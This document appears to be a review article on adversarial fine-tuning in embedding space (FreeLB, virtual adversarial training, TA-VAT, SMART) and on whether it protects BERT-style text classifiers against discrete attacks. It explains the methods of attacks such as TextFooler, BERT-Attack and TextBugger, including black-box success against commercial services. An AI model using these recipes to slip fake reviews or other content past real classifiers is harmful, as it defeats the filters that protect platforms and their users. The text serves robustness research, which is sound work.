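# Whether embedding-space adversarial fine-tuning makes language models robust to discrete attacks

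## What word embeddings, adversarial training and discrete attacks are

Adversarial training makes a neural network more robust by training it on inputs that an algorithm has altered to cause mistakes. Researchers first developed it for image classifiers, where the alteration is a faint change to the pixels. Text has no pixels, so the versions for language models alter the numbers into which a model converts each word before any other processing. An attacker, such as someone trying to get a fake review past a filter, usually can't change those numbers directly and can only change the text. It isn't obvious how much of the protection gained from training on altered numbers carries over to altered text.

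### From text to vectors

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, keeps most words whole and splits rare ones into pieces. The model then looks up each token's embedding, which is a list of numbers stored in a table. In the smaller version of BERT, each embedding has 768 numbers.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, write the lookup as a matrix product. A text of $n$ tokens is a matrix $Z$ with $n$ columns. Each column is a "one-hot" vector: a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary, and 0 everywhere else. With $V$ as the embedding table,

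$$X = VZ$$

is the sequence of $n$ embeddings. Apart from information about word position and the like, the rest of the network sees the text only through $X$. A text classifier is then a function $f_\theta(X)$ that returns a probability for each possible label, where $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the model, the table $V$ included.

BERT and its successor RoBERTa get most of their knowledge of language from large amounts of unlabelled text. Developers then fine-tune them, which means continuing the training on a smaller labelled dataset for one task, such as sentiment analysis (is this film review positive or negative?) or textual entailment (does this sentence follow from that one?). Methods such as FreeLB and SMART shift the embeddings during fine-tuning.

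### Attacks that change only the text

An adversarial example is an altered input that a model gets wrong although the right answer hasn't changed. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, state this for text as two conditions on the altered text $x'$:

$$f(x') \neq y, \qquad \mathrm{Sim}(x, x') \geq s_{\min}$$

Here $x$ is the original text, $y$ its true label, and Sim a score of how close two texts are in meaning.

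Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) give an example in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. Given a sentence saying that a runner in purple "strives for the finish line", their entailment model correctly predicted, with 86% confidence, that the sentence "A runner wants to head for the finish line" follows. When the attack changed "runner" to "racer" in the second sentence, the model's prediction changed to "contradiction".

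Discrete attacks sometimes change the right answer, which they are supposed to preserve. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) asked people to label original and attacked texts. The two sets of labels agreed 92% of the time on film reviews, but only 85% on entailment. For example, an attack might replace "kid" with "girl". A kid in a red hat running does not imply that a girl is running, so the model would be right to change its answer. Some of the attacks counted as successful in this literature are therefore the attacker's errors, not the model's.

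A discrete attack is any change to the text itself that aims to make the model err. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, sort these attacks by the size of the unit that changes: characters, words, whole sentences, or a mixture. The kinds that matter most for embedding-space training are these:

- Word substitution swaps a word for a near-synonym, as with "runner" and "racer".
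- Typos change characters. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, turn "foolish" into "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh" or "fo0lish". Older models with a fixed dictionary of whole words map every such string to a single "unknown" vector, which in effect deletes the word. BERT breaks an unfamiliar string into pieces, so one slip can change several embeddings and their number.
- Paraphrase rewrites the sentence with a different structure.
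- Distracting text leaves the original alone and adds a sentence that should make no difference to the answer.

People can also write misleading examples by hand. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark of adversarial versions of standard language tasks, includes such examples alongside word-level and sentence-level attacks.

A claim that a model resists attack means little without a threat model, a description of what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker can only submit texts and read the predictions and confidence scores. Black-box access is often enough for an attack to succeed. In 2018, the black-box version of TextBugger fooled Amazon's and Microsoft's commercial sentiment services on every film review tested.

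### How a greedy attack proceeds

TextFooler, an attack by Jin and colleagues, deletes each word of a text in turn and ranks the words by how much each deletion lowers the model's confidence in the right label. It then works down the ranking, replacing each word with the acceptable synonym that lowers this confidence most, and stops as soon as the prediction changes.

Most of the engineering in TextFooler goes into finding acceptable substitutes. For each word it targets, it takes up to 50 of the nearest words in a separate table of vectors chosen for finding synonyms. It keeps those with the same part of speech and discards any that make the whole sentence too different from the original, as measured by a sentence-similarity model. Ranking the words to target also matters a great deal. On short film reviews, the full attack reduced an ordinary fine-tuned BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%,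 while choosing the target words at random reduced it only to 68.3%.

Tests of defences repeatedly use two other attacks, BERT-Attack and TextBugger, which follow the same greedy pattern. BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) ranks words by masking them and takes replacements from the predictions of an ordinary BERT, which uses the surrounding sentence as context. For sentiment tasks it needs an extra filter against antonyms, since "good" and "bad" fit the same slot equally well. The black-box version of TextBugger finds the most influential sentences first, then the most influential words. For each word it tries four kinds of typo and a near-synonym, and keeps whichever lowers the model's confidence most.

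*TextAttack* (2020) presents a software library that builds discrete attacks from interchangeable parts: a goal, a kind of edit, a set of constraints and a search method. Researchers can therefore vary one part while keeping others fixed, but they can also give two quite different attacks the same name.

### Why gradients work on vectors and not on words

These attacks proceed by trial and error because the gradient, the usual tool for adversarial attacks on images, doesn't work on text. The gradient gives the rate at which the model's loss (a number for how wrong its answer is) changes as each input number changes. On an image, an attacker with access to the model moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, recomputes the gradient, and repeats.

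Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, observed that a word represented as a one-hot vector cannot be changed by an infinitesimal amount. The single 1 in the vector marks either "terrible" or "horrific", and nobody can submit a text containing a mixture of 99% one and 1% the other.

A gradient with respect to the words can be computed, so Alzantot and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they say this is impossible. The lookup $X = VZ$ is a matrix multiplication, which can be differentiated with respect to $Z$, and the white-box version of TextBugger uses gradients to find the influential words. But an attacker can't follow the gradient from one word to another, because it describes the effect of tiny changes and a word swap is a large one. The only sure way to learn what a swap does is to run the model on the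 result.

The number of possible swaps grows fast as more words are changed. In a 20-word review with 50 candidate replacements for each word, there are about 30 billion ways to change exactly four words. A greedy attack that tries each candidate once needs at most about 1,000 runs of the model, and TextFooler averaged 166 on reviews of that length. But a greedy attack can miss a damaging combination, so a model that withstands TextFooler might still be fooled by other swaps.

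### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Embeddings are ordinary lists of numbers, and gradients can guide small changes to them just as they do with pixels. That makes it possible to borrow the method that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out for images. They start from a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed perturbations and train the model to do well even on the worst of them:

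$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is an attack: for one example, find the change $\delta$ that raises the loss $L$ most. The outer minimisation is training: adjust $\theta$ so that the average loss under attack is low. Zhu and colleagues write the same objective for text, with the shift applied to the embeddings:

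$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(Z,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_F \leq \epsilon} L(f_\theta(X + \delta), y)\Big]$$

The subscript $F$ marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $\delta$. The perturbation radius $\epsilon$ is the largest shift allowed in training. With this norm, $\epsilon$ limits the total shift across the text, so the shift may be spread over all the tokens or fall mostly on one.

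No formula gives the inner maximum for a neural network, so training approximates it by projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step is

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\|_F \leq \epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha \frac{g(\delta_t)}{\|g(\delta_t)\|_F}\right)$$

where $g(\delta_t)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the shift and $\alpha$ is the step size. (The name says descent although the steps climb the loss.) The symbol $\Pi$ is the projection: if a step carries $\delta$ outside the allowed region, the projection brings it back to the nearest point inside. With $\epsilon = 1$ and a shift that has grown to length 1.25, for instance, it multiplies every entry by 0.8. After a few steps the training procedure updates $\theta$ on the shifted embeddings. Each step costs a full pass forward and backward through the network, which is expensive for a large model.

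Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD finds the worst-case perturbation by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient methods won't find a much worse perturbation, though it doesn't rule out a rare one that they miss.

The larger limitation is the definition of $\mathcal{S}$. A low loss under the worst perturbation in $\mathcal{S}$ guarantees robustness only to perturbations in $\mathcal{S}$. For images, $\mathcal{S}$ contains the small pixel changes that an attacker would actually make, but for text it is a ball around $X$ in embedding space, and nearly all the points in that ball don't correspond to any text.

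"Adversarial training" can also mean generating attacked texts and adding them to the training data. In early attempts, Alzantot and colleagues got no gain in robustness from 1,000 such texts, and Jin and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on film reviews only from 11.5% to 18.7%. Generating the texts is slow, and they cover a tiny part of the possible edits. Finding a shift in embedding space takes a few gradient steps and requires no list of synonyms.

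### Three claims that are easy to confuse

One claim that people make for embedding-space training is that it raises clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test examples that the model classifies correctly. Another is that it makes the model stable when its embeddings shift a little. Zhu and colleagues measure this stability as the largest rise in loss within the allowed radius:

$$\Delta L_{\max}(X, \epsilon) = \max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} L(f_\theta(X + \delta), y) - L(f_\theta(X), y)$$

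Their 2019 figures for RoBERTa show that a model can have one of the two properties without the other. CoLA tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, and MRPC tests whether it can tell if two sentences are paraphrases. A higher score is better, and a smaller rise in loss means a more stable model.

| Fine-tuning | CoLA score | CoLA median rise in loss | MRPC score | MRPC median rise in loss |
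|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.91 | 0.0006 | 91.67 | 0.0102 |
| PGD | 70.84 | 0.0128 | 91.17 | 0.0057 |
| FreeLB | 71.40 | 0.0001 | 91.17 | 0.0036 |

A better test score doesn't show that a model is more stable. On MRPC, both adversarial methods made the model more stable while its score fell by half a point, or about two sentence pairs. On CoLA, PGD training raised the score but left the model about twenty times less stable than ordinary fine-tuning did. The CoLA stability figure may be a fluke of training, since the same model also had an unusually high loss on the unshifted sentences.

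Robustness to discrete attacks is a separate claim with its own measure, accuracy under attack. This is the share of test examples that the model still classifies correctly after an attack has searched for a damaging change to each one, and it depends on both the model and the threat model. In the experiments of Li, Xu and colleagues, an ordinary fine-tuned BERT had a clean accuracy of 94.5% on a news dataset and an accuracy under attack of 19.1% against TextFooler. Two years earlier, Jin and colleagues had reported 12.5% for the same model and attack, with looser limits on the attacker.

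A static adversarial test set is a fixed collection of misleading examples made in advance, usually against other models. Testing a model on one takes less computation than attacking the model directly, but the test is easier to pass. When Jin and colleagues gave BERT film reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool an older kind of network, BERT still classified 87.9% of them correctly. An attack aimed at BERT itself reduced its accuracy on the same dataset to 13.6%.

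BERT's collapse under attack shows that high clean accuracy doesn't by itself make a model robust to discrete attacks. Stability in embedding space is a more promising route. An edit will fail if it moves the embeddings by less than $\epsilon$ and training has made the model's answer constant within that radius. But TextFooler judges whether two words are close in its own table of synonym vectors, while training measures $\epsilon$ in the model's table, and words that are close in one table may be far apart in the other.

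## The first experiments with perturbed word embeddings

In 2016, Miyato and colleagues trained a text classifier on shifted word embeddings, which as far as they knew nobody had done before. They wanted to regularise the model, which means keeping it from fitting the quirks of its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. They wrote that their strategy was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", because shifted embeddings match no word and attackers presumably can't reach them.

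Their argument explains why nobody would use such a shift as an attack, but not whether a model trained on shifts also resists word swaps. They ran no attacks to test this, and instead measured error rates on ordinary text and examined where words ended up in embedding space.

### The classifier and its embeddings

The classifier was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that was common before BERT. It processes a text one word at a time and updates a running summary, a list of 1,024 numbers, after each word. A second, small network turns the final summary into a probability for each label. The main dataset, IMDB, has 25,000 labelled film reviews for training, 25,000 for testing, and 50,000 with no label. Before being trained to classify, the LSTM was trained to predict the next word in both the labelled and the unlabelled reviews. The classifier was then trained starting from the resulting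 embeddings and weights.

Training on shifts of a fixed size can weaken their effect by enlarging the embeddings, without the intended gain in robustness. If training multiplies every embedding by ten and divides the next weights by ten, the answers on ordinary text stay the same, but a shift of a given length has a tenth of its former effect. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) had already found this problem in image classifiers. When they shifted the values inside the networks, the networks whose internal values had no upper limit learned larger values.

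To close the loophole, Miyato and colleagues replaced each embedding $v_k$ with a normalised one:

$$\bar v_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}, \qquad \mathrm{E}(v) = \sum_j f_j v_j, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(v) = \sum_j f_j \,(v_j - \mathrm{E}(v))^2$$

Here $f_j$ is the frequency of word $j$ in the training texts. Each coordinate now has mean 0 and variance 1, however large the numbers in the embedding table grow. Normalisation alone did not improve accuracy on IMDB (7.39% error with it, 7.33% without), so it can't explain the gains from adversarial training. Zhu and colleagues later dropped normalisation for FreeLB, so in principle a model could again reduce the effect of perturbations by enlarging its embeddings.

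### A single step along the gradient

Write $s$ for all the normalised embeddings of a text, laid end to end. The shift is

$$r_{\text{adv}} = -\epsilon \, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_s \log p(y \mid s; \hat\theta)$$

The vector $g$ points towards a higher probability for the correct label $y$, and the minus sign reverses it. The hat on $\theta$ means that training treats the current parameters as constants while computing the shift. The formula is a version of a shortcut that Goodfellow and colleagues had devised for images, which treats the loss as linear around the input. If the loss were linear, the worst shift would follow its steepest increase and have the maximum allowed length. The method is therefore PGD with one full-length step and no projection. The loss of a real network is not linear, so the shift is only roughly the worst case.

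The adversarial loss is the ordinary loss on the shifted embeddings of the $N$ labelled texts:

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid s_n + r_{\text{adv},n}; \theta)$$

Training minimises the sum of this and the usual loss on the unshifted text.

The perturbations move each word embedding only slightly. On IMDB, a normalised embedding has 256 coordinates, so its length is typically about 16. A radius of 5 worked well there, but it limits the perturbation of the whole review. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over an average review of 239 words, moves each embedding by about 0.3, or 2% of its length.

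### Virtual adversarial training

The adversarial loss needs to know the right label, so it can't use the 50,000 unlabelled reviews. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, had worked out a variant for images that can. It looks for the shift that most changes the model's own output, whatever that output is:

$$\Delta(r) = \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(\cdot \mid x; \hat\theta) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x + r; \hat\theta)\,\big]$$

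The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are the same. In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) explain that the method is called "virtual" because the model's current output stands in for the missing label. They argue that this is reasonable when there are many labelled examples, because the model's output should then be close to the truth.

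The one-step shortcut fails for $\Delta$. With no shift the two distributions agree, so $\Delta$ is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, which gives no direction to follow. The 2015 derivation therefore turns to the curvature:

$$\Delta(r) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^{\top} H r$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives at $r = 0$. Among shifts of length $\epsilon$, the worst one points along the dominant eigenvector of $H$, the direction in which $\Delta$ curves upwards most sharply.

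Finding that eigenvector exactly is too slow for a large input, so Miyato and colleagues approximate it by power iteration. They start from a random direction $d$, multiply it by $H$, rescale the result to length 1, and repeat if necessary. Each multiplication stretches $d$ most along the dominant eigenvector. If the curvature there is ten times the curvature in every other direction, one round makes that component ten times larger relative to the rest. Nor does anyone have to compute $H$, because the gradient a tiny distance $\xi$ away from the minimum gives the product directly:

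$$Hd \approx \frac{1}{\xi}\,\nabla_r \Delta(r)\Big|_{r = \xi d}$$

One round was enough in their experiments, and computing the gradient of the penalty then takes at most three forward-backward passes through the network.

The text version uses a single round too. It adds a small random vector $d$ to the embeddings, takes the gradient of the divergence there, and scales it to length $\epsilon$ to get $r_{\text{v-adv}}$. The loss then averages over all $N'$ texts, labelled or not:

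$$L_{\text{v-adv}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N'}\sum_{n=1}^{N'} \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(\cdot \mid s_n; \hat\theta) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid s_n + r_{\text{v-adv},n}; \theta)\,\big]$$

### Error rates against the baseline and random noise

Miyato and colleagues tested both losses on five datasets: IMDB, Elec (reviews of electronic products), RCV1 (news articles by topic), Rotten Tomatoes (film-review snippets of about 20 words) and DBpedia (Wikipedia pages by category). The baseline had the same pretraining and dropout, a standard regulariser that randomly blanks out part of the embeddings. The table gives the percentage of test examples each model got wrong.

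| Training | IMDB | Elec | RCV1 | Rotten Tomatoes | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.39 | 6.24 | 7.40 | 17.9 | 0.90 |
| Random noise, labelled texts | 7.20 | – | – | – | 0.85 |
| Random noise, all texts | 6.78 | – | – | – | – |
| Adversarial | 6.21 | 5.61 | 7.12 | 16.8 | 0.79 |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.91 | 5.54 | 7.05 | 19.1 | 0.76 |
| Both | 6.09 | 5.40 | 6.97 | 16.6 | – |

On IMDB, virtual adversarial training reduced the number of misclassified reviews by about 370 in a test set of 25,000. Its error rate matched the best earlier result, 5.94%, which came from a more complicated model.

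The noise rows are a check on whether shifts in any direction help as much as adversarial ones. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the gradient, so it barely changes the loss. With labelled reviews only, noise lowered the error by 0.19 points and adversarial shifts by 1.18, so the direction matters a lot. With the unlabelled reviews added, noise achieved about two fifths of the gain from virtual adversarial training, so some of that gain comes from smoothing the model over more text, regardless of direction.

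Goodfellow and colleagues had found an even larger gap on images of handwritten digits, where they did attack the trained networks. Adversarial training lowered the error on adversarial images from 89.4% to 17.9%, while networks trained on noise still got at least 86% wrong. Adversarial training also improved accuracy on ordinary images, which is one reason to wonder whether it would improve both accuracy and resistance to attack on text.

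On Rotten Tomatoes, virtual adversarial training alone made the classifier worse than the baseline. The dataset has fewer than 10,000 labelled snippets for training, and Miyato and colleagues had added millions of unlabelled Amazon reviews. They suspect that the loss on the unlabelled text overwhelmed the loss on the labelled text, so the classifier learned to give stable answers at the expense of correct ones. $L_{\text{v-adv}}$ doesn't prevent this, since it is zero for a classifier that gives every text the same answer.

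Even within embedding space, robustness to adversarial shifts did not always generalise to new text. As adversarial training on the labelled IMDB reviews continued, the loss under adversarial shifts on the test reviews fell and then rose, because the model was overfitting the task of resisting shifts. Virtual adversarial training, which used three times as many reviews, kept that loss low.

### How "good" and "bad" moved apart

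Pretraining put "good" and "bad" close together because they fit the same contexts, and after ordinary training "bad" was the third-nearest word to "good". This is a problem for a sentiment classifier, because a small shift could move a positive word's embedding most of the way to a negative word's.

Adversarial training moved "good" and "bad" apart. "Bad" fell to 19th among the nearest neighbours of "good", and to 21st with virtual adversarial training. The cosine distance between the two words (0 for the same direction, 1 for a right angle) rose from 0.36 to 0.46, but only to 0.38 with random noise. The 15 nearest neighbours of "great" moved closer to it, from distances of 0.24–0.40 to 0.16–0.33.

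If this holds across the vocabulary, true synonyms are close together, so swapping them changes little, and opposites are far apart, which is roughly what a defender would want. But Miyato and colleagues report it for only three words, all common and strongly tied to sentiment, while an attacker can pick any word in the review.

### Shifts towards real words

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, tried to bring the shifts closer to actual word swaps. They wanted people to be able to read a shift as a change of wording, and they left the goal of regularisation as it was. For the word at position $t$, with embedding $w^{(t)}$, they take the ten nearest words in the table and allow only combinations of the directions towards them:

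$$r^{(t)} = \sum_{k} \alpha_k^{(t)} d_k^{(t)}, \qquad d_k^{(t)} = \frac{w_k - w^{(t)}}{\|w_k - w^{(t)}\|_2}$$

The restricted method then applies the one-step rule to the weights $\alpha$ instead of the embeddings. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to all the weights and scales it to length $\epsilon$, which is set to 15, compared with 5 for the unrestricted method.

They expected the restriction to cost some accuracy, and mostly it didn't. These are their error rates, in percent, with their own re-implementation of the unrestricted method:

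| Dataset | Baseline | Any direction | Towards nearby words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 7.05 | 6.12 | 6.08 |
| Elec | 6.24 | 5.94 | 5.58 |
| RCV1 | 12.01 | 10.93 | 10.07 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 17.36 | 15.84 | 14.24 |
| DBpedia | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The two methods differ by ten reviews on IMDB. Barham and Feizi (2019) repeated the IMDB comparison with Sato's code in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* and got an error rate of 6.42% for both methods, against 7.31% for the baseline. On RCV1 the restricted method did clearly better, though both methods started from a weak baseline because the researchers lacked the computing power for full pretraining.

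The restricted shifts are easier to read. In one positive review, the largest shift moved "better" towards "worse". The unrestricted method's shifts matched no word well, and the closest match for one shift from "practise" was "UNFORTUNETELY". However, replacing "better" with "worse" may change the correct label, and training keeps the old one. Sato and colleagues also turned some shifts back into text by swapping the word with the largest shift. Changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie" flipped a trained model's answer from negative to positive. They give a few such examples but no success rate, and they did not test whether their training made such swaps less damaging.

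Barham and Feizi doubt that these shifts amount to word swaps. The weights $\alpha$ can be negative, so a shift may push a word away from its neighbours. They also found that shifted embeddings usually remained closer to the original word than to any other, with or without the restriction. A language model scored the restricted sequences as slightly less natural than the unrestricted ones. Their own version shifts only a quarter of the words in a review, each towards a single neighbour, and its error on IMDB was 6.46%, almost the same as that of the other versions. The gain in accuracy evidently depends little on which of these shifts is used, so it is a poor guide to whether the shifts resemble an attacker's edits.

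### A later test under attack

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, ran the experiment missing from the earlier papers. They trained an LSTM on IMDB with the 2016 method and attacked it with two synonym-swapping algorithms, Alzantot and colleagues' and PWWS. Accuracy under attack rose from 1.0% to 20.1% against the first and from 0.2% to 11.7% against the second. A convolutional network, which looks at short runs of words at a time, gained more. Its accuracy rose from 7.0% to 36.7% against the first attack and from 11.3% to 46.2% against the second. On an entailment dataset, two simpler models gained between 1.3 and 6.4 percentage points.

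The training gave some unintended protection, but the LSTM still failed on about four reviews in five under the first attack and nearly nine in ten under PWWS. Dong and colleagues' method reached 79.0% and 77.1% on the same LSTM. It replaces the ball around each word with the convex hull of its synonyms, the set of all weighted averages of their embeddings. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one, so a shift can't move away from the synonyms or overshoot them, and an extra term favours putting nearly all the weight on one word. Their training also adjusts the embeddings of all the synonyms at once, whereas training with a free shift adjusts only the embedding of the word in the text.

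The comparison somewhat favors the newer method, because its training uses the same set of allowed substitutions that the attacker chooses from. A real attacker may use words outside that set. The 2016 method did not use such a set, and its radius was tuned in the original experiments for accuracy on ordinary reviews, without considering attacks.

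## How FreeLB, SMART, ALUM and InfoBERT train a model

In 2019 and 2020, several groups adapted Miyato and colleagues' training method to BERT and RoBERTa. The larger version of RoBERTa has about 356 million parameters, so every extra pass through the network takes a lot of computation, and much of the design work aimed to find a useful shift in very few passes. FreeLB, SMART, ALUM and InfoBERT all involved researchers at Microsoft, and their author lists overlap. SMART and ALUM share four authors and use the same tiny radius. InfoBERT uses FreeLB's procedure whenever it trains on shifted embeddings.

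### FreeLB: one update from several shifts

Zhu and colleagues designed FreeLB to raise accuracy on unaltered text. They turned their "focus away from the security benefits of adversarial training" and studied generalisation, or performance on new examples.

Their starting point was an inefficiency in PGD. A backward pass that computes the gradient for the shift can also compute the gradient for the model's parameters at almost no cost. Ordinary PGD training discards the parameter gradients from every step except the last. FreeLB, short for Free Large-Batch, keeps them all. For each batch of training texts it works as follows:

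1. Draw a random shift $\delta_0$. Each of its $N$ entries lies between $-\epsilon/\sqrt{N}$ and $\epsilon/\sqrt{N}$, with every value in that range equally likely.
2. Run the model forwards and backwards on $X + \delta_0$ to get both gradients.
3. Divide the parameter gradient by $K$, the number of steps, and add it to a running total.
4. Move the shift a distance $\alpha$ along its own gradient. If it has left the ball of radius $\epsilon$, project it back.
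5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 from the new shift until the model has made $K$ passes.
6. Update $\theta$ once, using the total.

The procedure approximately minimises

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(Z,y)}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \max_{\delta_t \in \mathcal{I}_t} L(f_\theta(X + \delta_t), y)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{I}_t$ contains the shifts that lie within $\alpha t$ of the random start and within $\epsilon$ of zero. Each text contributes $K$ shifted copies to a single update, as if the batch were $K$ times larger. As published, the algorithm includes no unshifted copy, whereas Miyato and colleagues had added the adversarial loss to the ordinary one.

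FreeAT, an earlier method for images, also reused the parameter gradients, but it updated the parameters after every step. Each new shift was therefore slightly out of date, because its gradient was computed before the update. FreeLB avoids this by keeping $\theta$ fixed until all $K$ passes are done.

Dropout causes a similar problem, because a shift computed on one pass is applied to a slightly different network on the next. FreeLB draws one dropout pattern (a "mask") per update and uses it for all $K$ passes. In tests with RoBERTa, reusing the mask scored about one point higher on RTE, a small entailment dataset, and nearly two points higher on CoLA than drawing a new one for each pass.

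Zhu and colleagues chose the radius, step size and number of steps separately for each task in GLUE, a standard collection of nine language-understanding tasks. The first three columns of numbers below are their settings for RoBERTa. The last two are calculated from the published algorithm.

| Task | What the model decides | $\epsilon$ | $\alpha$ | $K$ | Typical length of random start | Farthest move along the gradient |
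|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Is this film-review sentence positive? | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| QQP | Do two questions ask the same thing? | 0.45 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| MRPC | Are two sentences paraphrases? | 0.4 | 0.04 | 3 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences? | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| MNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
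| CoLA | Is this sentence grammatical? | 0.2 | 0.025 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| QNLI | Does this sentence answer the question? | 0.15 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.15 | 0.03 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The ninth task, WNLI, had a much smaller radius of 0.01.

The values in the last column are smaller than $K\alpha$ because training doesn't use the final step. It computes the parameter gradients at $\delta_0$ through $\delta_{K-1}$, but not at $\delta_K$. With $K = 2$, the model trains on one randomly shifted copy of each text and one copy moved a single step along the gradient.

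The random start is also long. A number drawn uniformly from $\pm\epsilon/\sqrt{N}$ has an average square of $\epsilon^2/3N$, so the random shift has a length of about $\epsilon/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58 of the radius. With thousands of entries, this length hardly varies. On six of the eight tasks it is longer than anything the gradient adds. Since a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, the combined shift on SST-2 would have a length of about $\sqrt{0.35^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.36$, well short of the limit of 0.6. The random start does make it possible for the shift to reach $\epsilon$, as Zhu and colleagues remark, but only with an extremely unlikely draw. The radius therefore overstates how far the adversarial search goes. In practice the random part may have been smaller, since later work with the FreeLB code set the starting size separately, to 0.1 or to zero.

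FreeLB costs $K$ forward-backward passes per update, so fine-tuning takes roughly two or three times as long as usual.

### TA-VAT: separate scales for separate tokens

FreeLB limits the shift of a text as a whole and starts from fresh noise for every batch. In *TAVAT*, Li and Qiu (2020) objected to both choices. They argued that the same word appears in many sentences, so a good direction found for it once should be worth reusing. They also thought that important words should be allowed to move further than trivial ones. Li and Qiu had both worked on BERT-Attack, but their main aim in *TAVAT* was higher accuracy on ordinary text.

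Their method, token-aware virtual adversarial training (TA-VAT), keeps a second table alongside the embedding table, with one stored shift for each token in the vocabulary. When a token appears in a batch, its shift $\eta^i$ starts from the stored value. After $K$ ascent steps, the result goes back into the table. At each step, TA-VAT scales the shift of token $i$ by its length relative to the longest one in the text:

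$$n^i = \frac{\|\eta^i_t\|}{\max_j \|\eta^j_t\|}, \qquad \eta^i_{t+1} = n^i\left(\eta^i_t + \alpha \frac{g(\eta^i_t)}{\|g(\eta^i_t)\|}\right)$$

It then projects the shifts of all the tokens together onto a ball of radius $\epsilon$, as FreeLB does. The limit on each token is therefore relative rather than a fixed radius.

Suppose three tokens have shifts of length 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01, and each gradient points the same way as the existing shift. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the new lengths are 0.20, 0.075 and 0.011. The longest shift was ten times as long as the shortest and is now about eighteen times as long.

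The formula rescales every token's gradient to length 1, which erases the differences in gradient size, and then gives more room to tokens that already had long shifts. This differs slightly from Li and Qiu's description, which is that tokens with larger gradients get more room. FreeLB's step rescales the gradient of the whole text at once, so tokens with larger gradients already move further, and the complaint that a whole-text limit treats all tokens alike is only partly right.

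TA-VAT also adds a FreeLB-style shift $\delta$ of the whole text, and trains on $X + \delta + \eta$. Li and Qiu reused FreeLB's settings for a fair comparison, but each shift has its own limit of $\epsilon$, so together they can reach $2\epsilon$. They claim no overhead compared with earlier methods. The number of passes is the same, but the second table takes as much memory as the embeddings.

Despite its name, TA-VAT uses the true labels. Li and Qiu call the training "virtual" because the shifted embeddings match no real text.

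Li and Qiu added the stored shifts to BERT's embedding table and then fine-tuned the model in the ordinary way, without further adversarial training. Accuracy on RTE was 72.0%, compared with 63.5% for the original embeddings and 74.0% for TA-VAT itself. Even shifts learned on CoLA, a grammar task, raised RTE accuracy to 70.0%. So a good part of TA-VAT's benefit may come from better starting embeddings rather than from resistance to worst-case changes.

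### SMART: a penalty on changes in the output

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019) designed *SMART* to stop large models from overfitting small datasets. A model with hundreds of millions of parameters can memorise a few thousand labelled examples, and what they call "aggressive fine-tuning" can also erase what the model learned in pretraining. SMART adds one penalty for each problem.

The penalty on memorising is a form of virtual adversarial training. The total loss is

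$$\mathcal{F}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda_s \, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\tilde{x}_i - x_i\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \ell_s\big(f(\tilde{x}_i;\theta), f(x_i;\theta)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary loss on unshifted text, $x_i$ holds the embeddings of text $i$, and $\tilde{x}_i$ is a shifted version. For classification, $\ell_s$ is the symmetrised KL divergence:

$$\ell_s(P, Q) = \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$$

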